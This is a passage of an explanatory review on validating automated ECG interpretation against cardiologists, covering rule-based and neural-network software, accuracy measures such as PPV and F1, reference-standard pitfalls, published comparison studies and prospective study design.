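# Clinical validation of automated ECG interpretation against cardiologists

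## How software reads an ECG and how its readings enter care

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors order it more often than any other heart test, mainly to diagnose heart attacks, abnormal rhythms and problems with how the electrical impulse travels through the heart. In most modern machines, software also measures the tracing and prints a provisional diagnosis within seconds. Many if not most American ECGs already came from such machines when Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) wrote *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, a joint statement by US heart societies. Clinical validation means finding out how often the software is right, in which patients, how it compares with the cardiologists who would otherwise read the ECG, and whether using it improves patients' outcomes.

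### What the tracing shows

Each heartbeat starts as an impulse in the right atrium, one of the two upper chambers. The impulse crosses both atria, pauses at a relay called the atrioventricular (AV) node, and then spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. On the tracing, the atria produce a small bump, the P wave. The ventricles produce a tall spike, the QRS complex, and then a broader T wave as they recover. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, measures how long the impulse takes to reach the ventricles. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally level and shifts when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply.

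A lead is the voltage between two places on the body, or between one place and a combination of electrodes. The standard hospital ECG lasts 10 seconds and has 12 leads, which show the same beats from 12 directions. A heart attack in the lower wall of the heart therefore changes some leads but not others, and a reader uses this pattern to locate it.

Ambulatory monitoring records the heart from fewer directions than a resting ECG, but for much longer. The patient goes home wearing a recorder, often with only one to three leads, for a day or for weeks. One day contains 8,640 ten-second segments, so the recorder can catch an intermittent rhythm disturbance, though it is poor at locating a heart attack. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* reports that the volume of tracing tires clinicians and leaves reviews incomplete. Accuracy in one of these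 settings is a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

### From voltage to statement by rule

The older kind of ECG software is rule-based, meaning it measures waves and intervals and applies fixed criteria. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) documents one such program, on sale since 1980, in more than 300 pages.

The program first filters the signal, because breathing makes the baseline drift and muscle tremor adds noise. An older style of filter, set to remove the drift, can displace the ST segment, which can look like a sign of heart trouble. The program then finds the beats by adding up the filtered signal from all 12 leads and registering a QRS complex when the sum crosses a set level. It raises that level for 200 milliseconds (ms) so that the T wave does not count as another beat. Errors in finding the beats affect every later step.

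The program then groups the beats by shape, lines up those of the main shape and takes the middle voltage at each instant to produce one "median beat" per lead. GE Healthcare gives the example of five voltages, 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100. Their average is 26 but their median is 10, so a single noisy beat has little effect. The program marks where each wave starts and ends on the median beat, using the earliest start and the latest end in any lead, and calculates durations and heights.

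The program then applies the diagnostic criteria. If the rhythm is normal (sinus rhythm) and the PR interval is 210 ms or longer, it adds "with 1st degree AV block", meaning slow conduction to the ventricles. It tests for atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of contracting, after five other types of rhythm have failed to match. It then requires either an atrial rate above 400 a minute, or no regular atrial activity together with disorganised gaps between beats, where the range of those gaps exceeds 15% of their average. If the gaps average 800 ms, their range must exceed 120 ms.

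Anyone can inspect such rules and see their weak points. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives 200 ms as the limit for the same AV block, so a patient with a PR interval of 205 ms has the diagnosis under only one of the two rules. If noise hides the P waves of someone with an irregular heartbeat but no atrial fibrillation, the test for atrial fibrillation can still come out positive. The GE program does not test ventricular-paced ECGs for a heart attack, so the lack of a heart-attack statement on such a printout is not evidence against one. Bad recordings can cause errors under any rule. Kligfield and colleagues cite a figure that misplaced chest electrodes can alter the computer's statements in up to 6% of recordings.

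### From voltage to score by training

A neural network works from the ECG signal itself, without written criteria for PR intervals or irregular beats. At the usual rate of 500 samples a second, a 10-second ECG holds 5,000 voltages per lead, or 60,000 across 12 leads. Developers generally filter and rescale these voltages, as in *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients*. The network then passes them through many layers of arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each condition.

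The network's scores are meaningless before training. Developers run labelled recordings through the network, compare each score with the label, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over thousands or even millions of ECGs, then measure performance on recordings not used in training. Finally, someone picks a threshold, the score above which the software flags a recording. This kind of ECG analysis is called AI-ECG.

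What a network learns depends on its training labels as much as on its design. *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements* describes recordings from Shandong Provincial Hospital in China, where a cardiologist made each diagnosis with access to the patient's health record and the ECG machine's measurements. A network trained on such labels can pick up the cardiologists' habits, including their mistakes. Other teams pair each ECG with a separate test from about the same date, such as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), which lets a network find things that no cardiologist wrote on the ECG report.

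Neural networks are less transparent than rule-based programs. A doctor who doubts a rule-based reading of "1st degree AV block" can measure the PR interval, but can't check a neural network's score of 0.83 that way. Some software uses both methods, such as GE's rule-based program, which gained a neural-network tool for suspected heart attacks in 2011. Some research systems fall in between, applying a statistical model to hand-picked measurements. *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction* (Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) covers 108 studies up to May 2026. Neural networks were the main method in 58 of them and in-between models in 22.

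### One ECG through a hospital

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A nurse attaches the electrodes and presses a button, and seconds later the machine prints the tracing with its measurements and a provisional diagnosis. Some programs also flag conditions that need immediate attention. Philips (2019), for example, describes "Critical Value" statements for this purpose.

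An emergency doctor looks at the page next, with the computer's reading already on it, and decides whether to call the heart-attack team. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* notes that in many places this first reader has little experience of ECGs. In the over-read, which often comes after the treatment decision, a cardiologist or another designated physician opens the recording, corrects the provisional report and signs it. Kligfield and colleagues call for an over-read of every computer report, and GE Healthcare makes physician review a condition of using its program.

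Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 provisional reports from the GE program at Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, with the versions signed after over-reading. Physicians had altered 31.3% of the provisional reports. They removed "anterior infarct", a past or present heart attack in the front wall, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it, and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. The finding they added most often was a prolonged QT interval, a delay in the ventricles' recovery that can precede dangerous rhythms.

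These percentages measure disagreement, which is only loosely related to error. Any difference in the text counted as a change, even if only the wording differed. A wrong statement that the physician left in place counted as agreement, and physicians do leave some in place because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. The rate of changes rose from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 47.6% in 2015–16, then fell to 18.4% in 2023. Newer versions of the program probably explain part of the fall, but Chiu and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of turnover among the physicians, and eight people had read half of the sample.

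### What a cardiologist can see and what nobody can

All of this concerns rhythm, conduction and the visible signs of a heart attack, which a trained person can confirm by eye. Software that reads them is judged by comparison with good readers, and a cardiologist can overrule it after a quick look at the ECG.

Even a correctly read ECG can miss heart disease. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 people with heart attacks, of whom 30,759, about 8%, had a normal first ECG. Much heart disease leaves no mark on the ECG that a reader would recognise, but AI-ECG can detect some of it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, single out two discoveries. Neural networks can detect a low ejection fraction, meaning weak pumping by the left ventricle, which usually takes an echocardiogram to establish.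 Studies define this as expelling 50% or less, or 35% or less, of the ventricle's blood per beat. Networks can also identify people who have atrial fibrillation at other times from a 10-second ECG with a normal rhythm, plausibly because the scarring and enlargement of the atria that accompany the condition leave faint traces between attacks.

A cardiologist's over-read can't catch errors in this task, because the tracing shows no visible sign of the condition whether or not the patient has it. The only way to check a flag is another test, either an echocardiogram or weeks of monitoring. False alarms are therefore more burdensome than those a cardiologist could dismiss by looking at the tracing.

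Readers can see ST-segment elevation, a sign of a heart attack, on an ECG, but only an angiogram, an X-ray of the arteries with dye, shows whether an artery is blocked. The standard ST-elevation criteria find 43.6% of patients with a completely blocked artery, according to a study that Lin and colleagues cite. A program's measured accuracy for heart attacks therefore depends on whether the reference standard, which a study takes as the right answer, is a reader's interpretation of the ECG or an angiogram.

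### Measures of accuracy

A worked example makes the usual measures easier to keep apart. Lin and colleagues list the results of a network that flagged ejection fractions of 35% or less in 6,008 patients who also had echocardiograms. Its figures imply that about 7% of those patients had the condition. Scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded, they look like this:

| | Low ejection fraction | No low ejection fraction | Total |
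|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 58 | 123 | 181 |
| Cleared | 12 | 807 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 58 of 70, or 83%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 807 of 930, or 87%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 58 of 181, or 32%. About two-thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both above 80%.

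PPV falls as the condition gets rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a low ejection fraction, the same network would flag about 8 of them and 131 patients without the condition, and the PPV would drop to 6%. Another network in Lin and colleagues' review had higher sensitivity (92.6%) and specificity (93.8%), but its PPV was 6.9% because it ran on outpatients with no history of heart failure.

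The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low. With the counts in the table, it is 2 × 58 ÷ (2 × 58 + 123 + 12), or 0.46. F1 is popular in studies of rare rhythms because it leaves out the people correctly cleared, 807 in the table. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be badly misleading in those studies. It is 86.5% in the table, but a program that cleared everyone would score 93%.

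All these figures come from one threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 12 missed patients but add to the 123 false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across every threshold. It is the probability that the software ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network in the table had an AUROC of 0.918. This measures how well it ranks patients, but a hospital would still have to work out how many false alarms to expect.

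### The order of evidence

Evidence about ECG software comes in a rough order, from cheap and quick to slow and expensive:

1. Researchers run the software on stored recordings and compare its answers with a reference standard.
2. They run it on new patients, in the place where a hospital means to use it.
3. They test clinicians with and without the software's output.
4. They run trials of care, which measure whether patients get a diagnosis or treatment sooner or more often.
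5. They run trials of outcomes, which measure whether patients live longer or have fewer serious events.

Each step adds something the previous one left out, such as unfamiliar patients and machines, a clinician who ignores a correct flag, or a treatment that does little for the people the software identifies. The same software can therefore do well at one step and fail at the next.

Most of the studies that Elhussain and colleagues collected were retrospective, using public datasets or a single hospital's archive. Lin and colleagues searched for prospective studies of how AI-ECG affects care and found 11. Six were randomised trials, one of which had death as its primary outcome.

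## Measuring accuracy on stored recordings

Most published evidence on AI-ECG comes from stored recordings, and one study can cover millions of them. But someone has to decide what each recording shows, and for most ECG findings that takes one or more cardiologists.

### Cardiologists as the reference standard

Cardiologists often disagree about ECGs. In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*, Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) had nine cardiologists, eight of them electrophysiologists (specialists in heart rhythm), mark the rhythm in 328 half-minute recordings. Two of them agreed on the rhythm at a given moment 72.8% of the time. The recordings were harder than average because the team deliberately chose many with rare rhythms. Two readers who placed the start of the same rhythm a few seconds apart also counted as disagreeing for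 those seconds.

Doctors who grade finished reports disagree too. Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues (2021), in *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation*, asked three electrophysiologists to grade ECG reports from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, as ideal, acceptable with minor edits, or unacceptable. Of the reports that Mayo cardiologists had signed in routine care, one grader rated 10.6% unacceptable and another rated 2.8% unacceptable. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), was between 0.19 and 0.27 for pairs of graders on these reports.

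Researchers usually respond by appointing a panel, which settles each case by discussion or vote. Discussion can catch one member's slip, but panels still make mistakes, which lower the score of a reader who answers correctly. If a panel answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 ECGs and gets 50 wrong, a perfect reader disagrees with it on those 50 and scores 95%. A reader who is also wrong on 5%, but on different ECGs, scores 90%, because the panel's errors count against the reader too. A program that repeats all the panel's mistakes and makes no others scores 100%.

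A network trained on labels from readers similar to the panel could plausibly share the panel's errors. Hannun and colleagues' network tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms as individual cardiologists did. If software scores higher than cardiologists against a panel, it may read ECGs better or may just resemble the panel more closely, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

The highest sensitivity and F1 that a perfect reader can score against the panel's labels are much lower for rare conditions. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients have the condition, and that the panel mislabels 5% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. It misses 1 of the 20 and wrongly labels 49 others, so 68 patients carry the label but only 19 of them have the condition. The perfect reader flags all 20 sick patients but matches only 19 of the 68 labels, which gives it a sensitivity of 28% and an F1 of 0.43,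 though its accuracy is still 95%. Even if the panel wrongly labels only 1% of the healthy, the perfect reader's sensitivity is 66%.

A panel's procedure can also favour one of the methods being compared. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three paediatric cardiologists supplied the reference standard. They discussed an ECG only if at least one of them had found something abnormal, so anything all three missed was recorded as normal. They could also see a conventional program's measurements and suggested diagnoses, and the study then scored conventional software against their verdict. If the panel accepted a wrong suggestion because of automation bias, that mistake counted as a correct answer.

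Studies also define errors differently, so an error rate means little without its definition. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, the software misread about 39% of ECGs from 526 patients. The Mayo graders called 13.5% of the rule-based program's reports unacceptable, less than half the share that physicians altered in the study by Chiu and colleagues. The patients differed, and the Mayo graders counted only errors that required revision.

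### Diagnoses made without the ECG

Instead of a panel's reading, a study can use a diagnosis made independently of the ECG as its reference standard. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems, Abreulima and colleagues, 1991) was an international study that took this approach to compare nine programs with eight cardiologists. It used ECGs from 1,220 people, of whom 382 were controls, 291 had hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) in one or both ventricles, 516 had had a heart attack, and 31 had both conditions.

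The median cardiologist classified 76.3% of the cases correctly and the median program 69.7%. The gap ran through every condition reported:

| Condition | Cardiologists' median sensitivity | Programs' median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, front wall | 84.9% | 77.1% |
| Heart attack, lower wall | 71.7% | 58.8% |
| Hypertrophy, left ventricle | 63.9% | 56.6% |
| Hypertrophy, right ventricle | 46.6% | 31.8% |

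The best programs came close to the best cardiologists, so a buyer's choice of program mattered a good deal. More strikingly, the cardiologists were wrong on nearly a quarter of the cases and missed more than half of the right-sided hypertrophy. They would probably have scored much higher against a panel of colleagues, because a panel reading the same tracings would have missed many of the same patients. Readers who score 76% against independent diagnoses could therefore be as skilled as readers who score 95% against a panel.

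Networks did far better than doctors in several newer comparisons that used an outside reference. Lin and colleagues collected a set of such comparisons. For high blood potassium, which a laboratory measures directly, attending physicians detected 23.5% of cases from the ECG and a network detected 67.5%, both at a specificity of about 98%. The gap was much smaller for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries. Doctors had 62.5% sensitivity and 64.5% specificity, and the network had 70.8% and 69.7%, so neither was much use on its own. In another comparison, doctors detected 28.7% of cases of left-sided hypertrophy, whereas cardiologists had detected 63.9% in 1991. Doctors are unlikely to have become that much worse, but the patients and readers were different, so a score from one test set does not carry over to another.

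The ECG itself defines most rhythm disturbances, so there is no independent test to confirm them, and studies of software that detects them have to rely on expert readers.

### The contests of 2019 to 2021

The claim that neural networks read ECGs as well as cardiologists is based largely on four studies, all of which used expert readers as the reference. In the first, Hannun and colleagues trained a network on 91,232 half-minute recordings labelled by certified technicians. The recordings came from a single-lead chest patch that patients typically wore for about two weeks. The network assigned each segment of about 1.3 seconds to one of 12 classes: ten abnormal rhythms, normal rhythm and noise.

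The test used one recording from each of 328 other patients. The nine cardiologists formed three committees of three, and each committee agreed on the labels for a third of the recordings. The six cardiologists outside each committee read its recordings individually, for comparison with the network. The network's average F1 was 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the cardiologists, and its average AUROC was 0.97.

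The network did worse than the cardiologists on ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles, with an F1 of 0.681 against their 0.769. It detected more of the cases, 94.1% against 78.4%, but raised more false alarms. Hannun and colleagues reviewed the 16 recordings it had wrongly flagged. The committee had labelled ten of them idioventricular rhythm, which differs from ventricular tachycardia only in being slower than 100 beats a minute, but in seven of those ten the rate did reach 100 at some point. Relabelling the seven raises the network's F1 to 0.82. The argument is reasonable, but reviewing only one side's errors is likely to favour that side. iRhythm, which makes the patch, paid for the labelling and employed two of the researchers.

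Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, used the standard 12 leads of a hospital ECG instead of the single lead of a wearable patch. Their archive was also much larger, with 2.3 million ECGs from a telehealth service in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Their network checked for six findings. One is atrial fibrillation, and two are normal rhythms at an unusual speed, sinus bradycardia (slow) and sinus tachycardia (fast). The other three are conduction delays, namely first-degree AV block, right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block. The bundle branches are the two pathways that carry the impulse into the ventricles.

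The test set held 827 ECGs, and three experienced cardiologists provided the reference. For comparison, two cardiology residents, two emergency residents and two medical students each read half of the ECGs. The network's F1 was at least as high as theirs on every finding. Ribeiro and colleagues state in the abstract that it outperformed the cardiology residents, but they acknowledge that the difference was not significant for most findings.

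Only 13 of the 827 patients had atrial fibrillation. The network found 10 of them and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.87. The cardiology residents also found 10 but raised three false alarms, and those three ECGs account for their lower F1 of 0.77. Finding 10 of 13 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. Of the network's 20 errors, 12 were measurement errors, mostly in borderline cases, such as a heart rate just above 50 beats per minute that it classified as slow. A network does not apply a sharp cut-off unless training happens to produce one. A rule-based program handles these cases correctly as long as its measurements are correct.

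In 2021, J. Weston Hughes and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, widened the range to 38 findings. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AI model evaluates ECG data as well as cardiologists*, they trained the network on ECG files in a format that most hospitals have, with diagnoses that cardiologists had confirmed. When they tested it against the routine diagnoses on 91,440 ECGs, the AUROC was at least 0.96 for 32 of the 38 findings. On a smaller set of more than 300 patients, they scored the network, the cardiologists' routine diagnoses and GE's rule-based software against the diagnoses of a committee of three electrophysiologists.

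The network's average F1 was the highest of the three in all five groups of findings. It was lowest for enlarged heart chambers, at 0.60, and reached 0.81 for rhythm and 0.875 for a mixed group of other diagnoses. Cardiologists scored higher on some individual findings, including atrial fibrillation (0.88 against 0.85) and junctional rhythm, which starts near the AV node (0.73 against 0.53). The network scored above the hospital's own cardiologists even though it was trained on their routine diagnoses. A plausible explanation is that their errors vary from one reader to the next and partly cancel out over hundreds of thousands of ECGs. Errors that most of them share would not cancel out, and the committee might share those too.

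In the Mayo study, Kashou and colleagues compared whole reports, whereas Hughes and colleagues compared lists of findings. The Mayo team trained a network on most of an archive of nearly 2.5 million ECGs to write reports from 66 standard statements. They then took 500 random ECGs with three reports each: one from the GE program, one from the network and one signed by a Mayo cardiologist. All three reports were identical for 205 ECGs, and the team counted these as ideal without further review. The three electrophysiologists graded the reports on the other 295 without knowing the source of each report.

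| | Ideal | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 63.9% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| AI-ECG | 70.5% | 21.3% | 8.2% |
| Routine clinical reading | 74.5% | 19.5% | 6.0% |

AI-ECG clearly outperformed the rule-based program, but its difference from the cardiologists was not significant after Kashou and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Counting the 205 unreviewed ECGs as ideal also makes all three look better. Among the 295 ECGs that were graded, the share of unacceptable interpretations was 22.8% for the rule-based program, 13.9% for AI-ECG and 10.2% for the cardiologists. The grades also reflected more than the diagnosis. A report of "bundle branch block" was unacceptable if it didn't name the side, while describing a clearly enlarged atrium as having "borderline" enlargement was acceptable.

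*Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 study in which a network diagnosed 658 of 828 ECGs correctly (80%). Physicians with more than 12 years of experience averaged 621 correct diagnoses (75%).

### Software that writes the report

Since then, attention has shifted to language models, neural networks that generate text. Older networks score each item on a fixed list, while a language model can write a whole report. The input is often a picture of the tracing, which suits clinics that have only paper ECGs.

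ECG-GPT is the largest example so far. Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, trained it on 2.9 million ECGs and their reports from Yale's hospitals. They drew each recording as an image in one of four page layouts so that the model would not depend on one machine's format. They tested it on 250,589 ECGs from 57,860 patients who were not in the training data. The reference standard was the report signed by a cardiologist.

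Free-text reports are hard to compare, so Khunte and colleagues used several methods. They measured similarity of meaning on a scale where identical reports score 1, and the median was 0.90. The useful part of this scale is narrow, because most ECG reports use similar phrases and even reports paired at random scored 0.73. They also searched both reports for 26 diagnoses and scored each one, as one would for an ordinary network. Accuracy for these diagnoses ranged from 93% to 99%, and AUROCs for the main rhythm disturbances from 0.80 to 0.95.

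Accuracy is a poor guide here, because only 0.69% of the ECGs in the development set had a report of an acute heart attack. The area under the precision–recall curve is more informative. It is roughly the average PPV as the threshold falls and the software catches more cases. Random guessing would score about the same as the prevalence, which is under 0.01 here. ECG-GPT scored 0.18 for acute heart attacks, well above guessing but low enough that most of its alarms would be false at many thresholds. It scored between 0.50 and 0.86 for the main rhythm disturbances. These tests measure how closely the model reproduces reports that experts had signed, although Khunte and colleagues call the model's reports "expert-level". The model performed worse on some images from other hospitals.

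Other teams have placed language models on a scale of human seniority. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, built LuminaECG by fine-tuning a small general model on ECG images with the waves marked in colour, so that it would tie its statements to measurements. They tested it on the 827 Brazilian ECGs and compared its F1 with the trainees' scores from 2019:

| Finding | ECGs with it | LuminaECG | Students | Emergency residents | Cardiology residents | Network of Ribeiro and colleagues |
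|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | 28 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Left bundle branch block | 30 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sinus bradycardia | 16 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 13 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Sinus tachycardia | 36 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
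| Average | | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Gao and colleagues place LuminaECG above the emergency residents and below the cardiology residents. Each of these "tiers" consists of two people who split the ECGs between them, so LuminaECG's lead of 0.01 over the emergency residents means very little. The older network, built for these six findings, still has the best average by a wide margin. LuminaECG's advantage is a readable report with measurements, including a heart rate that was off by 0.43 beats a minute on average.

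LuminaECG looked weaker on a harder list of findings. Gao and colleagues checked 4,396 ECGs from PTB-XL, a public German collection, for 11 findings they classed as critical, including ventricular tachycardia, ST elevation and complete AV block. LuminaECG detected 50.8% of the critical findings in these recordings. Because it misses about half of them, it is not ready to be used alone, whatever its score on six common findings.

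General chatbots with no special training on ECGs did far worse on the same test. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 9.6% of the critical findings, GPT-5.4 identified 7.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%. Between 63% and 72% of the statements from Claude, GPT and the open Qwen models had no basis in the recording, while Gemini mostly left findings out. In a separate test of measurement, the best general models were off by around 25 ms on the PR interval, an error that can easily push a normal interval past the limit for AV block. Newer models may do better.

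Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, found the same kind of invented statement in a wide range of general and medical models, and advised the public not to trust such readings without an independent check. They trained a model to follow the steps of an ECG textbook, and they present it as more reliable. When Gao and colleagues ran that model on records from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a large US archive that both teams had used for training, it identified 1.1% of the critical findings. Each team's model scored best on the test that team had designed, so a test by a group without a competing model would be stronger evidence.

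Chatbots scored much higher in older, smaller studies. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, describes a test in which ChatGPT-4 read 17 of 27 ECG images correctly, compared with 13 for Google's Bard and 6 for Microsoft's Bing. In *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms*, ChatGPT-4 agreed with an emergency physician on 18 of 20 ECGs. The physician's readings were also the reference standard, so ChatGPT-4 could not have outscored the physician.

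Chatbots are unlikely to have got worse between ChatGPT-4 and GPT-5.4, so most of the difference must come from the tests. The 20 ECGs in the pilot were clear teaching examples from two public websites, and the model may well have been trained on them and their answers. PTB-XL consists of recordings from real patients, and the model had to write a report without being asked about specific findings. The pilot's 18 out of 20 is also compatible with a true rate as low as 68%.

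### What inflates the scores

Accuracy figures most often look flattering because of how researchers chose the cases, often for good reasons. A random sample of 328 patients would include very few with the rarer rhythms, so Hannun and colleagues deliberately picked patients who had them. They warn that their F1 scores would not hold in the general population. In one of their comparisons, the network had a sensitivity of 86.1% and a specificity of 94.1% for atrial fibrillation and flutter (a related rhythm). At those rates, F1 is 0.90 if half of the patients have the condition but 0.36 if only 2% have it, because false alarms then far outnumber true cases.

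Long recordings make this worse. That network works in stretches of 1.28 seconds, and a day contains 67,500 of them. At a specificity of 99.6%, the cardiologists' average for ventricular tachycardia, a healthy person would get about 270 false flags a day. The cardiologists' average comes from isolated snippets, but when they read a day's recording they can also look at what came before and after each stretch.

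Selection can also make the cases harder or easier. Lin and colleagues note that in one contest on heart attacks, nearly half of the patients without STEMI were having another type of heart attack, which made the task harder than telling sick patients from healthy ones. Most collections, however, contain few difficult patients. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* covers 681 people with an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Cardiologists found inverted T waves in 74% of them, but the software gave 82.2% no abnormal diagnosis, so at least 56% had inverted T waves and received no abnormal diagnosis. Such a failure would barely change the accuracy measured in a test on general hospital patients.

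Choosing thresholds on the test recordings is a less visible problem. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold for each finding that gave the highest F1 on the 827 test ECGs. Only 13 of these showed atrial fibrillation, so reclassifying one of them changes sensitivity by 8 percentage points, and the best threshold may be one that happens to suit those 13 people. The trainees could not adjust their answers in this way. To compare sensitivities, Hannun and colleagues set the network to the specificity that the cardiologists had reached on the test recordings. This is a fair way to compare two readers, but a hospital cannot do it because it must fix its threshold before the patients arrive. Choosing the threshold on separate recordings avoids the problem, and Ribeiro and colleagues had set aside about 50,000 for tuning.

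Archived ECGs are also cleaner than those recorded on wards. Khunte and colleagues used only ECGs with a continuous signal in all 12 leads and, for the test, only those with a cardiologist's confirmed report. Kashou and colleagues excluded no ECGs, but their archive held only those that staff had accepted as good enough when recording them. A program that is right on 95% of clean tracings and 60% of poor ones would be right on 91.5% overall if one tracing in ten were poor, but a study that excluded the poor ones would report 95%. Noise also causes errors by human readers. It accounted for 4 of the Brazilian network's 20 errors and 9 of the cardiology residents' 38, so excluding noisy ECGs may even hide an advantage of the software.

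The very large test sets have a different weakness because their labels come from routine reports, since convening a panel for 250,589 ECGs is impractical. A routine report usually starts as the output of a rule-based program, and any mistake the physician leaves in place is archived as a cardiologist's diagnosis. A network can learn that mistake in training and then be scored as correct for repeating it in the test. The comparison favors the rule-based program even more, since its own text is the starting point of the reference standard. Hughes and colleagues had good reason to use both these large sets and the small panel-labeled sets, which have trustworthy labels but too few cases.

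Repeat patients may also inflate scores, because a network may do better on someone whose earlier ECGs were in its training data. Mayo's 2.5 million ECGs came from about 720,000 people, an average of more than three each. Hannun and colleagues and Khunte and colleagues made sure no patient was in both the training and test sets. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained their network with the same separation and found no significant change, so the effect is probably small for common findings in a very large archive.

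Tests on stored recordings can also leave cardiologists with less information than they have at work, where they know the patient's age and symptoms and can often check an earlier ECG to quickly tell a new abnormality from an old one. In Hannun and colleagues' study, the cardiologists had only 30 seconds of one lead and none of the notes from the original monitoring. Hannun and colleagues acknowledge that for many of the disputed recordings, nobody could say for certain whether the committee or the network was right. At Mayo, the cardiologists who had signed the routine reports knew the patients, but the three electrophysiologists grading the reports saw only the tracings. A signed report that relied on the patient's history could look wrong to the graders, so some of the 6% they called unacceptable may have been correct.

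## Measuring accuracy on new patients where the software will be used

Tests on stored ECGs overstate the accuracy of software mainly because researchers choose the recordings after the fact. A prospective accuracy study avoids this because researchers settle on the software, the threshold and the reference standard first, and then test every suitable patient who arrives. Most prospective studies of AI-ECG so far have taken place at the hospitals that developed the software, as Lin and colleagues point out, so studies elsewhere are especially valuable.

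### How to run the study

A sound study enrols consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry criteria over a set period. Staff who enrol people only when they have time will miss those who arrive on a busy night or go straight to treatment. Requiring written consent also leaves people out, since the sickest often cannot give it.

Researchers must lock the software and its threshold before the first patient arrives, so that the same ECG gets the same result throughout the study.

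The software should run silently during the study, reading live ECGs without showing clinicians its output. If clinicians saw the output, they would order more blood tests and angiograms for the flagged patients and find more heart attacks among them, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Silent running also protects patients from untested software and reveals practical faults, such as ECG files that never arrive. Some researchers instead enrol patients prospectively and run the software on their ECGs later. This also keeps the output from influencing clinicians, but it doesn't reveal faults in live operation.

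The expensive part is giving the reference test to patients whom the software cleared. In the earlier example, 70 of 1,000 patients have a low ejection fraction, and the network flags 58 of them along with 123 of the other patients. If only the 181 flagged patients have echocardiograms, the hospital gets the PPV right, at 32%, but doesn't find out about the 12 patients the network missed. If doctors later find 4 of the 12 because of symptoms, the sensitivity will appear to be 94% (58 of 62) when it is really 83% (58 of 70). One study in Lin and colleagues' review followed up 217 patients whom a network had flagged for an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. The review could list only a PPV for it, 7.8%.

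One solution is to recruit people who are having the reference test anyway. In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, researchers in London used an electronic stethoscope to record a single-lead ECG from patients who had come for an echocardiogram. Every patient had the reference test, whatever the neural network predicted. But doctors had already seen a reason to order the echocardiograms, so these patients were probably sicker than the people a screening programme would test.

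Another solution is to scan all the flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. Scanning one in three of the 819 cleared patients would find about 4 of the 12 missed cases, and the researchers would multiply that count by three to estimate the total. This saves 546 scans, but the estimate would be based on about four people.

### Sorting ECGs in Utrecht

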